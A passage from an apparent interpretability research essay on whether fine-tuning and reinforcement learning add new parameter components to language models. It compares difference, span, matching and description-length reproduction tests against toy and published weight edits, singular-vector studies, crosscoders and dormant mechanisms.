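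Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) include a check of that sort in *Delta-Crosscoder*. They take the three features that look most specific to the fine-tuned model and add each one's direction to the base model's activations as well. If the base model then shows the fine-tuned behaviour, it already had the ability but rarely used it.

### What the old parts can reproduce

The reproduction test applies a similar idea to weights. Let the old write directions be the columns of a matrix $U$ and the old read directions the columns of $V$. Every combination of rescaling and rewiring then has the form

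$$W + U M V^\top,$$

where the entry $M_{ij}$ is the strength of the added connection from read direction $j$ to write direction $i$. Diagonal entries rescale old subcomponents, and the other entries rewire them. The test compares how close one can get to the trained network with and without a free rank-one piece $ab^\top$:

$$D_0 = \min_{M} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\; f(x \mid W + UMV^\top)\big),$$

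$$D_1 = \min_{M,\,a,\,b} \; \mathbb{E}_x \, D\big(f(x \mid W'),\; f(x \mid W + UMV^\top + ab^\top)\big).$$

The training added a component if $D_0$ is above some tolerance $\varepsilon$ and $D_1$ is not. The inputs $x$ must include those on which the trained network behaves differently. If the training changed several matrices, each gets its own $M$, and the search covers all of them together.

This gives sensible results in the pentagon. The doubling needs one nonzero entry in $M$. The rewiring needs two, one to remove the old connection and one to add the new one. No $M$ works for the sixth feature, because none of the old subcomponents reads the sixth input.

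Adding the new column alone isn't enough either, because it would overlap with two old columns by 0.81, whereas neighbours in the hexagon overlap by 0.5. Four old columns also have to turn, so $D_1$ allows $M$ to vary as well. Pairings can produce these turns. Column 2, for instance, becomes 0.91 of itself plus 0.22 of column 1. Under $D_1$, the new column then counts as one new component and the turns count as adjustments. When both matrices rotate together, the behaviour stays the same, so $D_0$ is zero and nothing counts as new.

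Lingam and colleagues use updates of the form $UMV^\top$ to fine-tune models. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune with few trainable parameters, freezes the old weights and adds a trainable low-rank matrix with free read and write directions. Their method, SVFT, takes its directions from the SVD of the old matrix and trains only some entries of $M$. The table gives results for the 2-billion-parameter model Gemma-2B on school mathematics problems.

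| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SVFT, diagonal entries only | 0.19 million | 40.3% |
| SVFT, randomly chosen entries | 6.35 million | 50.0% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 0.82 million | 33.0% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 26.2 million | 43.1% |
| Full fine-tuning | 2.5 billion | 52.7% |

Rescaling alone beat free rank-one updates, and new pairings of old directions came close to full fine-tuning. But singular vectors aren't mechanisms, so we can't infer from these scores whether the task required a new mechanism. The scores do show that researchers can run the search behind the reproduction test on models far larger than any that VPD has decomposed.

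### A limit on description length

Lingam and colleagues also prove that if every entry of $M$ is free, $W + UMV^\top$ can equal any matrix of the same size. Their proof is for singular vectors, but the same holds for any read and write directions that both span the whole space. $D_0$ is then zero for every update, so under the reproduction test as it stands, no change that training makes to the matrix can count as new.

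Whether this happens in practice is partly a matter of counting dimensions. The value matrix with 226 alive subcomponents has $226 \times 226 = 51{,}076$ possible pairings. If its read directions are all independent of one another, and its write directions are too, its 589,824 dimensions divide as follows:

| Kind of change | Dimensions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Old read direction, old write direction | 51,076 | 8.7% |
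| One old end, one new end | 244,984 | 41.5% |
| New read direction, new write direction | 293,764 | 49.8% |

Here "old" includes any mixture of old directions. A random update would split in about these proportions, so finding half of an update in the bottom row would not be evidence of new mechanisms.

The 226 alive subcomponents therefore leave plenty of room for something new, but how much depends on the threshold for being alive. VPD had 1,024 subcomponents for this matrix, enough to span all 768 dimensions on both the input and output sides, and some of the rarely used ones may be dormant mechanisms. If all 1,024 were counted, pairings could express any update.

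In the pentagon, the five write directions already span the plane. A column at 30 degrees, where no feature has pointed before, is therefore 0.70 times column 1 plus 0.53 times column 2. Superposition makes this unavoidable, because a network that represents more features than it has dimensions must add new ones in a space that the old ones already span.

The set of old directions could also include those that other matrices read or write. A write direction may be new to one matrix even though later matrices already read it. Bushnaq and colleagues made an edit like this by hand when they changed a subcomponent that responds to emoticons so that it wrote along the output direction for the letter "o". Cao and colleagues score the link between an earlier component and a later one by multiplying how strongly they are active together by the dot product of the earlier one's write direction and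 the later one's read direction. Counting every direction that some other matrix reads or writes would bring the old set still closer to spanning the whole space.

What separates old from new, then, is how many pairings the update needs. Naming one of 51,076 pairings takes 15.6 bits, and storing its strength takes another 16, for a total of about 32. A free rank-one piece of this matrix consists of 1,536 numbers, which take 24,576 bits. Adding the piece shortens the description only if it saves about 780 pairings. The reproduction test can use this by looking for the cheapest description that is accurate enough:

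$$\min_{M,\,k} \; n(M)\,\big(\log_2 C^2 + b\big) + k\,b\,(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D \le \varepsilon.$$

$C$ is the number of old subcomponents, $n(M)$ is the number of nonzero entries in $M$, $b$ is the number of bits per stored number, $d_{\text{in}}$ and $d_{\text{out}}$ are the matrix's input and output dimensions, and $k$ is the number of free rank-one pieces. $D$ is the remaining divergence from the trained network. The value of $k$ at the minimum is the number of subcomponents that training added. This formula is a reconstruction based on the same principle as the description lengths in APD and VPD.

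The boundary this test draws is partly a convention. At 16 bits per number, a free piece takes as many bits to describe as about 780 pairings, but at 8 bits the figure is about 520. The choice of code matters even more. A rank-one piece that reads a mixture of 30 old directions and writes a mixture of 30 others has 900 entries as a list of pairings, so it counts as new. If the code may store the two mixtures separately, the same piece needs only 60 numbers and counts as rewiring. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. Researchers using the test would do better to report how the divergence falls as the number of bits grows, with and without free pieces, than to give a single yes or no.

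The test can also go wrong in two ways that no choice of code will fix. First, the search for $M$ may fail even though a good $M$ exists, which would make the old parts look insufficient. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by rewiring a model by hand and checking whether the search recovers the change.

The opposite error occurs when the old parts imitate the new behaviour by a route the trained network doesn't take, just as a set of unrelated expert networks can imitate a target network. A direct check is to split the actual update. One version of the model keeps only the part of the update that connects old read directions to old write directions, and another keeps only the rest. If the new behaviour survives in the first version and disappears in the second, the trained network relies on its old directions.

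### Whether rewiring counts as new

Rewiring creates a new parameter component by definition. The rewired column of the pentagon is a different vector in parameter space from all five old ones, and a correct decomposition of the edited network would list it in place of the column that disappeared. The network also does something it didn't do before. If the old directions already span the whole space, everything a matrix learns consists of new connections between them, so excluding rewiring could leave almost nothing that counts as new.

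The case against calling a rewired subcomponent new is that the network could already detect feature 1 and signal feature 3, so training only had to connect them. The change takes two pairings, or about 63 bits by the figures above, compared with 24,576 bits for a free piece. Someone who had labelled the old subcomponents might also be able to predict what a rewired one does by combining the label of what it reads with the label of what it writes. This wouldn't work for a truly new read direction, because it would have no existing label.

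Such predictions are less reliable when features overlap. Suppose training keeps feature 1's old column and adds a connection to column 3. Columns 1 and 3 add up to 0.62 times column 2, so the network outputs feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3, which a reader of the list of changes would expect. The update is a single pairing of old directions, but its description doesn't mention the feature it affects.

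On balance, rewiring should be its own category, because a test that merged it with strengthening old mechanisms or building new ones would leave part of the dispute about further training unsettled. The reproduction test can distinguish all three with separate counts of the diagonal entries, other pairings and free pieces in the shortest description.

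## Three weight changes whose answer is known

The pentagon is a toy model, but three published edits to small language models allow a similar check. Researchers wrote or constrained each weight change, so they know what it did. One edit changes the strength of a single subcomponent, another replaces a write direction, and the third swaps write directions between subcomponents. None of these studies tried to detect new components, and none decomposed its edited model again, so we can apply the tests only to the formulas for the edits.

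Two of the studies compare their edits with LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), who introduced the method in *LoRA*, write its added low-rank matrix as a product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows (they also multiply $BA$ by a constant). $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model, and afterwards one can add $BA$ into $W$ for good. For the 175-billion-parameter model GPT-3, this cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of up to 10,000.

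At $r = 1$, the added matrix is a single outer product, like a VPD subcomponent, and training can choose both of its directions. LoRA can therefore add a new component to a matrix, but training may instead settle on directions that the matrix already uses.

### One number for German

In June 2026 Bushnaq, the first author of the VPD paper, tried fine-tuning the 67-million-weight transformer by changing only the strengths of existing subcomponents. This was a hackathon project at Goodfire, the company behind much of the work on VPD. The goal was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while keeping its ability to predict English. Training raised the loss on German text to that of uniform guessing and penalised changes from the original model's predictions on English text.

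The best version trained a single number, the strength of one subcomponent in the value matrix of the last layer. The table shows how much German text each method needed to reduce the model's performance on German to chance while raising the English loss by less than 0.1.

| What training could change | Trained numbers | German tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of one subcomponent | 1 | about 4 |
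| Rank-1 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 55,000 | 32 |
| Rank-4 LoRA on all 24 matrices | about 221,000 | 32 |

Training produced two solutions. One made the subcomponent's strength negative, so that the subcomponent wrote the opposite of its usual output, and the other made the strength very large. The negative solution worked better, probably because it does less damage elsewhere than an oversized signal does.

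Bushnaq had started with 16 subcomponents, chosen by how strongly they were related to German. This version beat rank-1 LoRA when there was very little German text, but LoRA overtook it as the amount grew. The subcomponent version also often badly damaged the model's French, Spanish and Italian, as did LoRA. This happened partly because of a mistake in the set-up, where the text meant to protect other abilities was all English, and partly because most of the subcomponents weren't specific to German. A language model had labelled them from example texts, and 13 of the 16 labels were about foreign text in general, while only one mentioned German alone.

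Keeping only that one left French and Spanish almost unaffected, although nothing in the training protected them. Italian still got worse. The texts that activate the subcomponent suggested that its label was wrong and that it also responds to Italian. A rank-1 LoRA confined to the same value matrix needed less German than the LoRAs on all 24 matrices, but more than the single number did. It still damaged all three languages, so picking the right matrix was not enough to prevent the damage.

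The comparison of four tokens with 32 makes the method look better than it is. Bushnaq calls it cheating in a sense, because both the decomposition and the procedure that labelled the subcomponents had already used a lot of German text. The choice of a single subcomponent also came after the damage to other languages was known. The result is still decent evidence that the subcomponent is a real part of how the model handles German, since a meaningless direction would be unlikely to leave French and Spanish intact.

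### Letting training add connections

Changing only the strengths of subcomponents can't teach the model much. Bushnaq proposes a looser version in which training may also change the subcomponents themselves, but only along the read and write directions of other subcomponents that the researcher has picked in advance. The researcher would specify which parts the new behaviour should involve, and gradient descent would find the connections between them.

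In the notation of the reproduction test, this means choosing beforehand which entries of $M$ may be nonzero. Lingam and colleagues do the same with singular vectors, and *LoRA-XS* (2024) trains a small matrix of connections between a weight matrix's leading singular vectors. Neither method has labels for its directions, so researchers can't use them to choose connections by meaning. Bushnaq has not tried the looser version.

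Training a model only along existing directions would help test where new abilities come from. If it learned a skill as well as an unrestricted model did, the skill would not require new directions. The unrestricted model might still have built some, so one would have to examine its update too.

### A new output for emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues made the second edit by hand, with no training. They found six subcomponents in one MLP matrix of the same transformer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They took one of the six and replaced its write direction $u$ with the output direction for the token "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face:

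$$W' = W - \Big( u + s\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|} \Big) v^\top.$$

Here $u_o$ is the output direction for "o" and $s$ sets the strength. The dot product of $v$ with the activations is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes the push towards "o" positive.

The edit worked, but LoRA did better when trained on enough data. Bushnaq and colleagues trained LoRAs on the same matrix to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon and to leave other predictions unchanged. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on general text. LoRAs trained on 10 examples had smaller side effects near emoticons than the manual edit did, but larger ones on general text. LoRAs trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the manual edit in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges that LoRA did better.

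VPD had in effect labelled the LoRAs' training data, though, since the examples were the places where the chosen subcomponent was important. The manual edit, meanwhile, was the first technique that Bushnaq and colleagues tried, and it ignores the layer between the edited matrix and the output. They say they picked the task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted to it. The experiment therefore shows that one can redirect a subcomponent predictably in a favourable case, but not how often such cases occur.

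### Swapping "np" and "pd"

Vigouroux and Sharkey made the third edit in a larger transformer, with 12 blocks and 85 million parameters outside its embeddings. They used targeted decomposition, again with the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", and found 248 subcomponents. When they ablated these one at a time, some affected only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt, and some both.

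Ablating the subcomponents specific to a prompt erased its completion but hardly changed the model's predictions on other text, with a KL divergence below 0.01. As a control, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed the model using only the two prompts, leaving out the ordinary text that their method normally also trains on. The resulting subcomponents also reproduced the right completions, but ablating them badly damaged the model's predictions on other text.

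They then tried to make the model complete numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np". They chose two pairs of subcomponents in block 9, one in the attention layer's value matrix and one in an MLP matrix, each with a member specific to numpy and a member specific to pandas. In each pair they exchanged the write directions and left the read directions alone. If $u_1 v_1^\top$ is the numpy subcomponent and $u_2 v_2^\top$ the pandas one, the edit to each matrix has the form

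$$\Delta W = -\,u_1 v_1^\top - u_2 v_2^\top + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\, u_2 v_1^\top + \frac{a_1}{a_2}\, u_1 v_2^\top,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the dot products that the two read directions produce on their own prompts. The ratios keep the outputs at their usual size. If $a_1 = 2$ and $a_2 = 3$, for example, the numpy reader must write $u_2$ at 1.5 times its old length.

The completions switched as predicted, including when the import lines appeared within ordinary code. The divergence stayed below 0.1 on most tokens of general text, even where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for other reasons. Vigouroux and Sharkey chose the two pairs in advance and tried no others, so they did not pick a success from many attempts.

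Of the three changes, this one gives the best evidence that read and write directions are meaningful separately. The decomposition's training only weakens subcomponents and never pairs the read direction of one with the write direction of another. But short memorised sequences are an easy target, as Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge. Cao and colleagues also report editing weight components in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

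### The four tests on the three edits

The German edit is a rescaling and the numpy edit a rewiring, so a good test should find no new component in either. The emoticon edit lies somewhere between rewiring and a new component. Going by the formulas, the tests give these results:

| Test | German (negative strength) | Emoticons | numpy and pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | new | new | new |
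| Span | not new | new | new |
| Matching, whole subcomponents | new | probably new | probably new |
| Reproduction | not new: one rescaling | depends on which directions are old | not new: connections between old directions |

The matching test gets the German edit wrong because making a subcomponent's strength negative gives it a cosine similarity of −1 with its old self, the worst match possible. Ignoring signs would fix this, but the test would then miss the pentagon's rewiring unless its threshold was above 0.81. That threshold is too strict for a language model, where VPD's subcomponents vary too much between runs.

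The reproduction test handles the German edit easily. Identifying one of about 10,000 subcomponents takes 13.3 bits and storing its new strength takes 16, so the edit takes about 29 bits in total. The rank-1 LoRA takes about 885,000 bits at the same precision.

The emoticon edit exposes a gap in the test. Its read direction is old, but its write direction comes from a matrix that VPD did not decompose, the one that converts the model's final activations into token scores. If output directions for tokens count as old, the edit adds one connection. Otherwise, the test has to build the "o" direction from the edited matrix's own write directions, and it may need as many as 768 of them. With 1,000 subcomponents alive in that matrix, 768 connections would take about 27,600 bits, compared with 61,440 for a free rank-one piece, so the test would report one change as 768 rewirings. If the old write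 directions don't span the space, it may report a new component instead.

Adding a third kind of entry to the description would fix this. The entry, which is also a reconstruction, would reuse an old read direction and store a new write direction, or the reverse. The emoticon edit would then take about 12,300 bits and count as a half-new component.

The German and numpy edits could also test whether the search for $M$ recovers a known change. It should find one nonzero entry for German and eight for numpy and pandas, four that remove old connections and four that add new ones. This experiment would take little work because the edited models and their decompositions already exist.

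### Why behaviour is not enough

A model can lose a language or switch two completions without gaining a component, so a large change in behaviour is not evidence of a new component. In the German experiment, one method changed a single strength and LoRA added 24 free matrices, yet both reduced German performance to chance and mostly preserved English. Side effects don't distinguish the methods either, since LoRA and the version that rescaled 16 subcomponents both damaged French, Spanish and Italian.

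All three edits remove or redirect something the model could already do. A test that always returned "nothing new" would be correct on both the German and numpy cases, so these cases can reveal false positives but not false negatives.

Running the German edit backwards also gives a case where the correct answer is "nothing new". Resetting one number in the damaged model raises its performance on German from chance to the normal level, so the ability appears without a new component.

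Nor does a tiny update that improves a model settle the matter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, used reinforcement learning to bring an 8-billion-parameter model to 91% on school mathematics problems by training 13 numbers. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives the form of the update:

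$$\Delta W = U \Sigma \Big( \sum_i t_i P_i \Big) V^\top,$$

where $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from the leading part of the old matrix's SVD, the $P_i$ are fixed random matrices, and the $t_i$ are the trained numbers. The update stays within old singular directions. But each trained number changes many connections at once, and singular directions aren't mechanisms, so nobody knows whether the correct answer here is strengthening, rewiring or something new.

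The numpy ablation could supply the missing case. The model without its numpy subcomponents would serve as the old network, and the intact model as the new one. The new network would then have an ability the old one lacks, and researchers would know exactly which subcomponents produced it. They could decompose the ablated model and see whether the tests identify the restored subcomponents as new. Nobody has published such an experiment, and it would be easier than the real problem because the later layers of the ablated model can already use the restored output. Other subcomponents may also still use some of the same directions, so "rewiring" could be the right answer for part of the change. Even so, a test that missed the restored subcomponents entirely could hardly be trusted to find components that training had built from nothing.

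## Whether fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add components

No published study appears to have decomposed a language model's weights before and after training, or at a series of checkpoints, and compared the components. Cao and colleagues leave such "parameter diffing" for future work, and Bushnaq and colleagues do the same with a related proposal to sort training updates by subcomponent. The evidence on whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning adds components is therefore indirect.

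The nearest attempt is a May 2026 blog post, *SVD and VPD*, in which the pseudonymous bigsnarfdude (2026) ran VPD on MLP matrices in five layers of a 13-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning. In some of them the number of subcomponents used per token fell from about 60 to as few as 2, and in one it rose to 93. The post interprets this pattern as showing what fine-tuning added. But nobody decomposed the base model, so the pattern may have existed before fine-tuning. The run also stopped after 11,800 of 50,000 planned steps and allowed only 128 subcomponents for matrices whose rank can reach 5,120.

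The post also applies SVD to the difference between the two checkpoints. At layer 5, the leading write direction of the difference had a cosine of 0.94 with a direction that the blogger had already linked to an "authority register" in the model's activations. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.014, so the match is not a coincidence. But, as with the flower-related directions in *From Weights to Concepts*, fine-tuning may only have strengthened something that was already there. *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* also finds that the leading directions of a weight difference match the behaviours that fine-tuning taught, but concedes that the method can't handle superposition or fully account for mechanisms. Neither result gets past the difference test.

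### Singular vectors before and after

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*, fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on common-sense questions and applied SVD to its weight matrices before and after. The largest singular values grew, and the rest hardly changed. The leading singular vectors became almost perpendicular to the original ones, while the lower ones changed little. They conclude that fine-tuning introduces a few new, task-specific directions.

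This is a matching test with singular vectors in place of subcomponents. Si and colleagues compared each vector only with the old vector at the same position in the list, so a change in order can hide a match. Suppose a matrix's two largest singular values are 3.0 and 2.9. Raising the second by 7% makes it 3.1 and swaps the order of the two. The cosine at both positions drops from 1 to 0, although the only change was a slight rescaling.

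*Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) reports the opposite result, that the leading singular vectors and values mostly persist through fine-tuning, with exceptions mainly among models that handle both images and text. This fits better with how little the weights of most released models change. But a stable spectrum is weak evidence that training added nothing. Altaf added random noise to a model's weights, matched in size to a real update. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 60% to 5%, but the effective rank of the weights, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, barely changed. A small new mechanism could easily leave effective rank almost unchanged too.

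*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) uses a better rule for matching singular vectors. It calls a high-ranking singular vector of the trained matrix an intruder dimension if it has low cosine similarity to every singular vector of the original matrix, whatever its rank. Models trained with LoRA have intruder dimensions, and fully fine-tuned models mostly don't, even when the two do equally well on the task.

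Training can produce an intruder dimension by strengthening an old component as well as by adding a new one. This is possible because singular vectors must be orthogonal, while mechanisms in superposition are not. Suppose an old subcomponent's write direction is an equal mixture of 25 old singular vectors, so that its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$. If training strengthens this subcomponent until it dominates the matrix, its write direction becomes the leading singular vector, and its cosine with any old singular vector is at most 0.2. The span test would correctly classify this change as a rescaling, provided it used the real subcomponents.

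A new component can also be missing from the top singular vectors, because a free rank-one piece ranks high only if it is large compared with what the matrix already contains. The contrast between LoRA and full fine-tuning may therefore reflect how each method spreads its changes over the matrix, since LoRA has to concentrate its changes in a few strong pieces. The studies of singular vectors don't establish whether either method builds mechanisms.

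### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning leaves most weights unchanged in their stored form, yet its updates have nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether training only the changed weights was enough. They returned to the starting model, froze every weight that the original run had left unchanged, and repeated the training with the same data and settings. They tested two methods, one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers and one that rewards correct reasoning. The repeated runs gave the same values as the originals for 94.0% and 90.5% of weights, respectively, and for all weights under a looser tolerance. Their accuracy was slightly higher on average than that of the full runs.

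The number of weights that training changes is weak evidence of how many mechanisms it changes, so a small, self-sufficient set of changed weights is not necessarily a small adjustment to existing mechanisms. Changing only the diagonal of a $768 \times 768$ matrix alters 0.13% of its entries but can produce an update of rank 768. A single new rank-one component, by contrast, usually alters every entry.

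The rank of the update bears more directly on the span test. A rescaling of old subcomponents has rank at most equal to the number of subcomponents rescaled. VPD found 226 alive subcomponents in the value matrix discussed earlier, so any rescaling of them has rank at most 226. Mukherjee and colleagues measured updates at 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank, which for a matrix of that size would be at least 761, too high for a pure rescaling of the alive subcomponents. However, much of that rank may be meaningless. Altaf finds that in the reinforcement-learning stage of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, rounding error may account for much of the rank measured by simply counting directions.

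Rounding also explains most of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained five models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. At each step about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same value in the 16-bit format the model computes in. A change to a weight $w$ alters its 16-bit value only if the change is larger than roughly $|w|/256$, which is about 0.000039 for a weight of 0.01. A typical step at their learning rate is about 0.000003, so the 16-bit value changes only after around 13 steps in the same direction. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where these small steps add up.

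A weight that looks unchanged may not have crossed its threshold yet. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning goes on, as expected if small steps accumulate. So in the difference test, even a result of "no change" depends on the number format and the length of training.

*The Path Not Taken* argues that rounding only partly explains which weights change, because training moves some regions of the weights much more than others. It compares five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights in two runs overlapped by 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% for random sets of the same size. The overlap disappeared when the researchers rotated the model's weights in a way that left its outputs unchanged.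 Which weights change therefore depends on the coordinates in which the model stores them, which is another reason not to count changed weights as mechanisms.

The same paper finds that reinforcement learning mostly avoids changing the strongest singular directions of the old weights, whereas supervised fine-tuning targets them. Training only the weights tied to those directions gave the worst results, while training small weights away from them came close to matching unrestricted training. These results could mean that reinforcement learning strengthens old mechanisms that are individually weak or rarely used, or that it builds new ones where the old matrix has little effect. Singular directions can't distinguish between these explanations, but the span test could if someone ran it with real subcomponents.

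*Sparsity Curse* also reports that supervised fine-tuning runs converge on shared principal directions, while reinforcement-learning runs do not. This is compatible with the overlap in *The Path Not Taken*, because two updates can change the same entries and still point in opposite directions. But it is evidence against the simplest explanation, that every run strengthens the same few existing parts by similar amounts.

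### Decomposing gradients

Training computes its updates from gradients, so one could decompose the gradients. Chrisman and colleagues (2025) do this with local loss landscape decomposition (L3D). *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) says that L3D learns directions in parameter space and reconstructs the gradient for each input from only a few of them. The gradients measure how a small change to the weights would alter the divergence between outputs. Unlike VPD's subcomponents, L3D's directions can have higher rank, and they needn't sum to the network's weights.

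This suits the study of updates, because a step of plain gradient descent is a sum of such gradients. Researchers could learn L3D's directions on the old model, then measure how much of a later update lies in their span. This would be a span test with a different list of old parts, and it is a reconstruction. The result would also mean something different, because an L3D direction is a way the network's behaviour can easily change, whereas a parameter component is something the network already contains. An update inside the span of L3D's directions could therefore still build a mechanism that the old weights lacked.

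L3D would fail in the opposite way on the pentagon's sixth feature. Small changes to that feature's column have no effect at first, so the column's gradient is zero on every input with a single active feature. L3D would have no direction for the column and could not classify the change as old or new until training had moved the column some distance. L3D on a single checkpoint covers only the immediate neighbourhood of the weights, so studying a whole training run would need many checkpoints.

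### How crosscoders invent new features

Crosscoders, which learn one dictionary of features for two models, have already been through the kind of trouble that parameter diffing can expect. As mentioned earlier, most of the features that seemed exclusive to a chat model in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, by Minder and colleagues, were artifacts, partly because of the sparsity penalty. If $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j^{\text{old}}$ and $d_j^{\text{new}}$ are its directions in the two models, the standard penalty is

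$$\mu \sum_j f_j \big( \|d_j^{\text{old}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{new}}\| \big).$$

Consider a feature that both models have, with strength 1 in the new model and 0.2 in the old one. Let its activation be 1 whenever it occurs. For a true strength $s$, the crosscoder chooses the length $\hat{s}$ that minimises $(\hat{s} - s)^2 + \mu \hat{s}$, which gives

$$\hat{s} = \max\big(0,\; s - \mu/2\big).$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the new model's direction has length 0.75 and the old model's has length 0. The feature looks exclusive to the new model, although training made it only five times stronger.

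Minder and colleagues corrected this in two ways. To detect false exclusives, they go back to the activations and fit a single number for each model:

$$\beta_j = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_x \big\| \beta f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{new}} - h(x) \big\|^2,$$

where $h(x)$ is the part of that model's activations that the feature might explain. A ratio $\beta_j^{\text{old}} / \beta_j^{\text{new}}$ near 0 means that the feature really is exclusive, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. In the example the ratio is 0.2. To prevent false exclusives, they replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. Once a feature is among those kept, a longer direction costs nothing, so the crosscoder has no reason to shrink 0.2 to 0. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) combines both corrections to predict the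 side effects of fine-tuning.

The size of the dictionary also matters. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a synthetic test with known shared and exclusive factors. With 1,024 features for 700 factors, the test reproduced a gap seen in real models between how often exclusive and shared features are active. The gap disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors, so what seemed to be a property of the models came partly from too small a dictionary. Crosscoders can also miss real changes. Kassem and colleagues found that existing versions struggle with narrow fine-tuning, which changes a model only slightly, so they added a loss that favours directions in which the two models differ.

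VPD doesn't penalise the length of its subcomponents, so it avoids this exact form of shrinkage, but its penalty on importance can have a similar effect. If an old subcomponent affects the output so little that ignoring it adds less to the loss than the penalty for using it, VPD gives it an importance of zero and leaves it off the list of alive subcomponents. If fine-tuning then makes it five times stronger, enough to outweigh the penalty, it joins the list and looks new. The equivalent of Minder and colleagues' correction would be to search the old weights directly for any subcomponent that appears only in the new list.

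### Dormant mechanisms

Unused mechanisms cause the same error on a larger scale. VPD measures importance on data, so a mechanism that the network never uses on that data has zero importance, however strong it is. VPD may leave it in the residual component or assign it to a subcomponent that never counts as alive. Either way, it is missing from the list of old parts.

Suppose researchers decompose the five-feature pentagon network on data in which feature 5 never occurs. They find four alive subcomponents, one for each of the first four columns. They then decompose the same weights on data that include feature 5 and find a fifth subcomponent. Its read direction is at right angles to the other four, so the best match for the whole subcomponent is 0.00, just as it was for the truly new sixth feature. The fifth subcomponent therefore counts as new under the matching test, even though the network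 hasn't changed.

The other tests get this case right, since there is no update to explain. They fail once training touches the dormant column. Let training double column 5, which is a rescaling. If the old list contains only four subcomponents, nothing in it reads input 5, and every test calls the change new:

| Test | Weights unchanged, feature 5 added to the data | Column 5 doubled, old list made without feature 5 | Column 5 doubled, old list made with feature 5 |
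|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | not new | new | new |
| Span | not new | new | not new |
| Matching, whole subcomponents | new | new | not new |
| Reproduction | not new | new | not new: one rescaling |

A list made from narrow data can also be wrong about the parts it contains. Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a version of this network using a single input feature. The subcomponents were correct for that feature, but their weights on the other four inputs were arbitrary because the data didn't constrain those weights.

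A decomposition that targets one kind of text can miss many of a model's components. Decomposing the 67-million-weight transformer with CSS code as the target yielded 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for general text. A model built from only the 1,638 behaved much like the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6. On every other kind of text tested, the divergence was 2 or more, and on English the reduced model mostly predicted "the". The rest of the original model's abilities were in the residual components. Someone who had only the CSS list and then fine-tuned the original model on English would find thousands of subcomponents that seemed new but were there before fine-tuning.

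Language-model developers routinely create this situation. Fine-tuning data often differ from the original training text in format and subject, and in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own answers, which may not resemble anything in a general text collection.

The natural remedy is to decompose both models on both kinds of data. Barez and colleagues describe a similar design for activations. Researchers start with a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, then train it further on the base model with the fine-tuning data, next on the fine-tuned model with the base data, and finally on the fine-tuned model with the fine-tuning data. Only features exclusive to the last setting are likely to come from the fine-tuning. For VPD, the simplest version would be to decompose each model on the same mixture of the two datasets. The proportions have to match because the frequency penalty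 depends on how often each subcomponent is used.

A cheaper check, which is a reconstruction, needs no list of old parts. For a subcomponent $uv^\top$ of the new weights, one can calculate how much of its strength the update supplied:

$$s = \frac{u^\top \Delta W\, v}{\|u\|^2 \|v\|^2}.$$

An unchanged dormant column gives $s = 0$, and a doubled one gives 0.5. The sixth feature gives 1, while the four columns that turn to make room for it give 0.02 or 0.09. The rewired column gives 1.81, because training also had to remove a part that pointed the other way. This check would show that a dormant mechanism isn't new even if nobody had looked for it in the old model. It can't distinguish rewiring from a new component, and it becomes less exact when read directions overlap, as they do in a language model. Any error in the decomposition of the new weights also affects $s$.

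Shared data do not activate every dormant mechanism. Suppose a late layer of the old model already reads some direction, but no earlier layer writes along it on any text. If fine-tuning changes an early layer so that it writes there, the late layer starts to contribute. The old model still doesn't use this mechanism on the same text, so decomposing the old model on both datasets leaves it out. Researchers could feed the new model's activations into the old late layer to see whether it responds. But a matrix gives some output for almost any input, so a response doesn't show that the old model had a working mechanism there.

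### Redundant and very rare mechanisms

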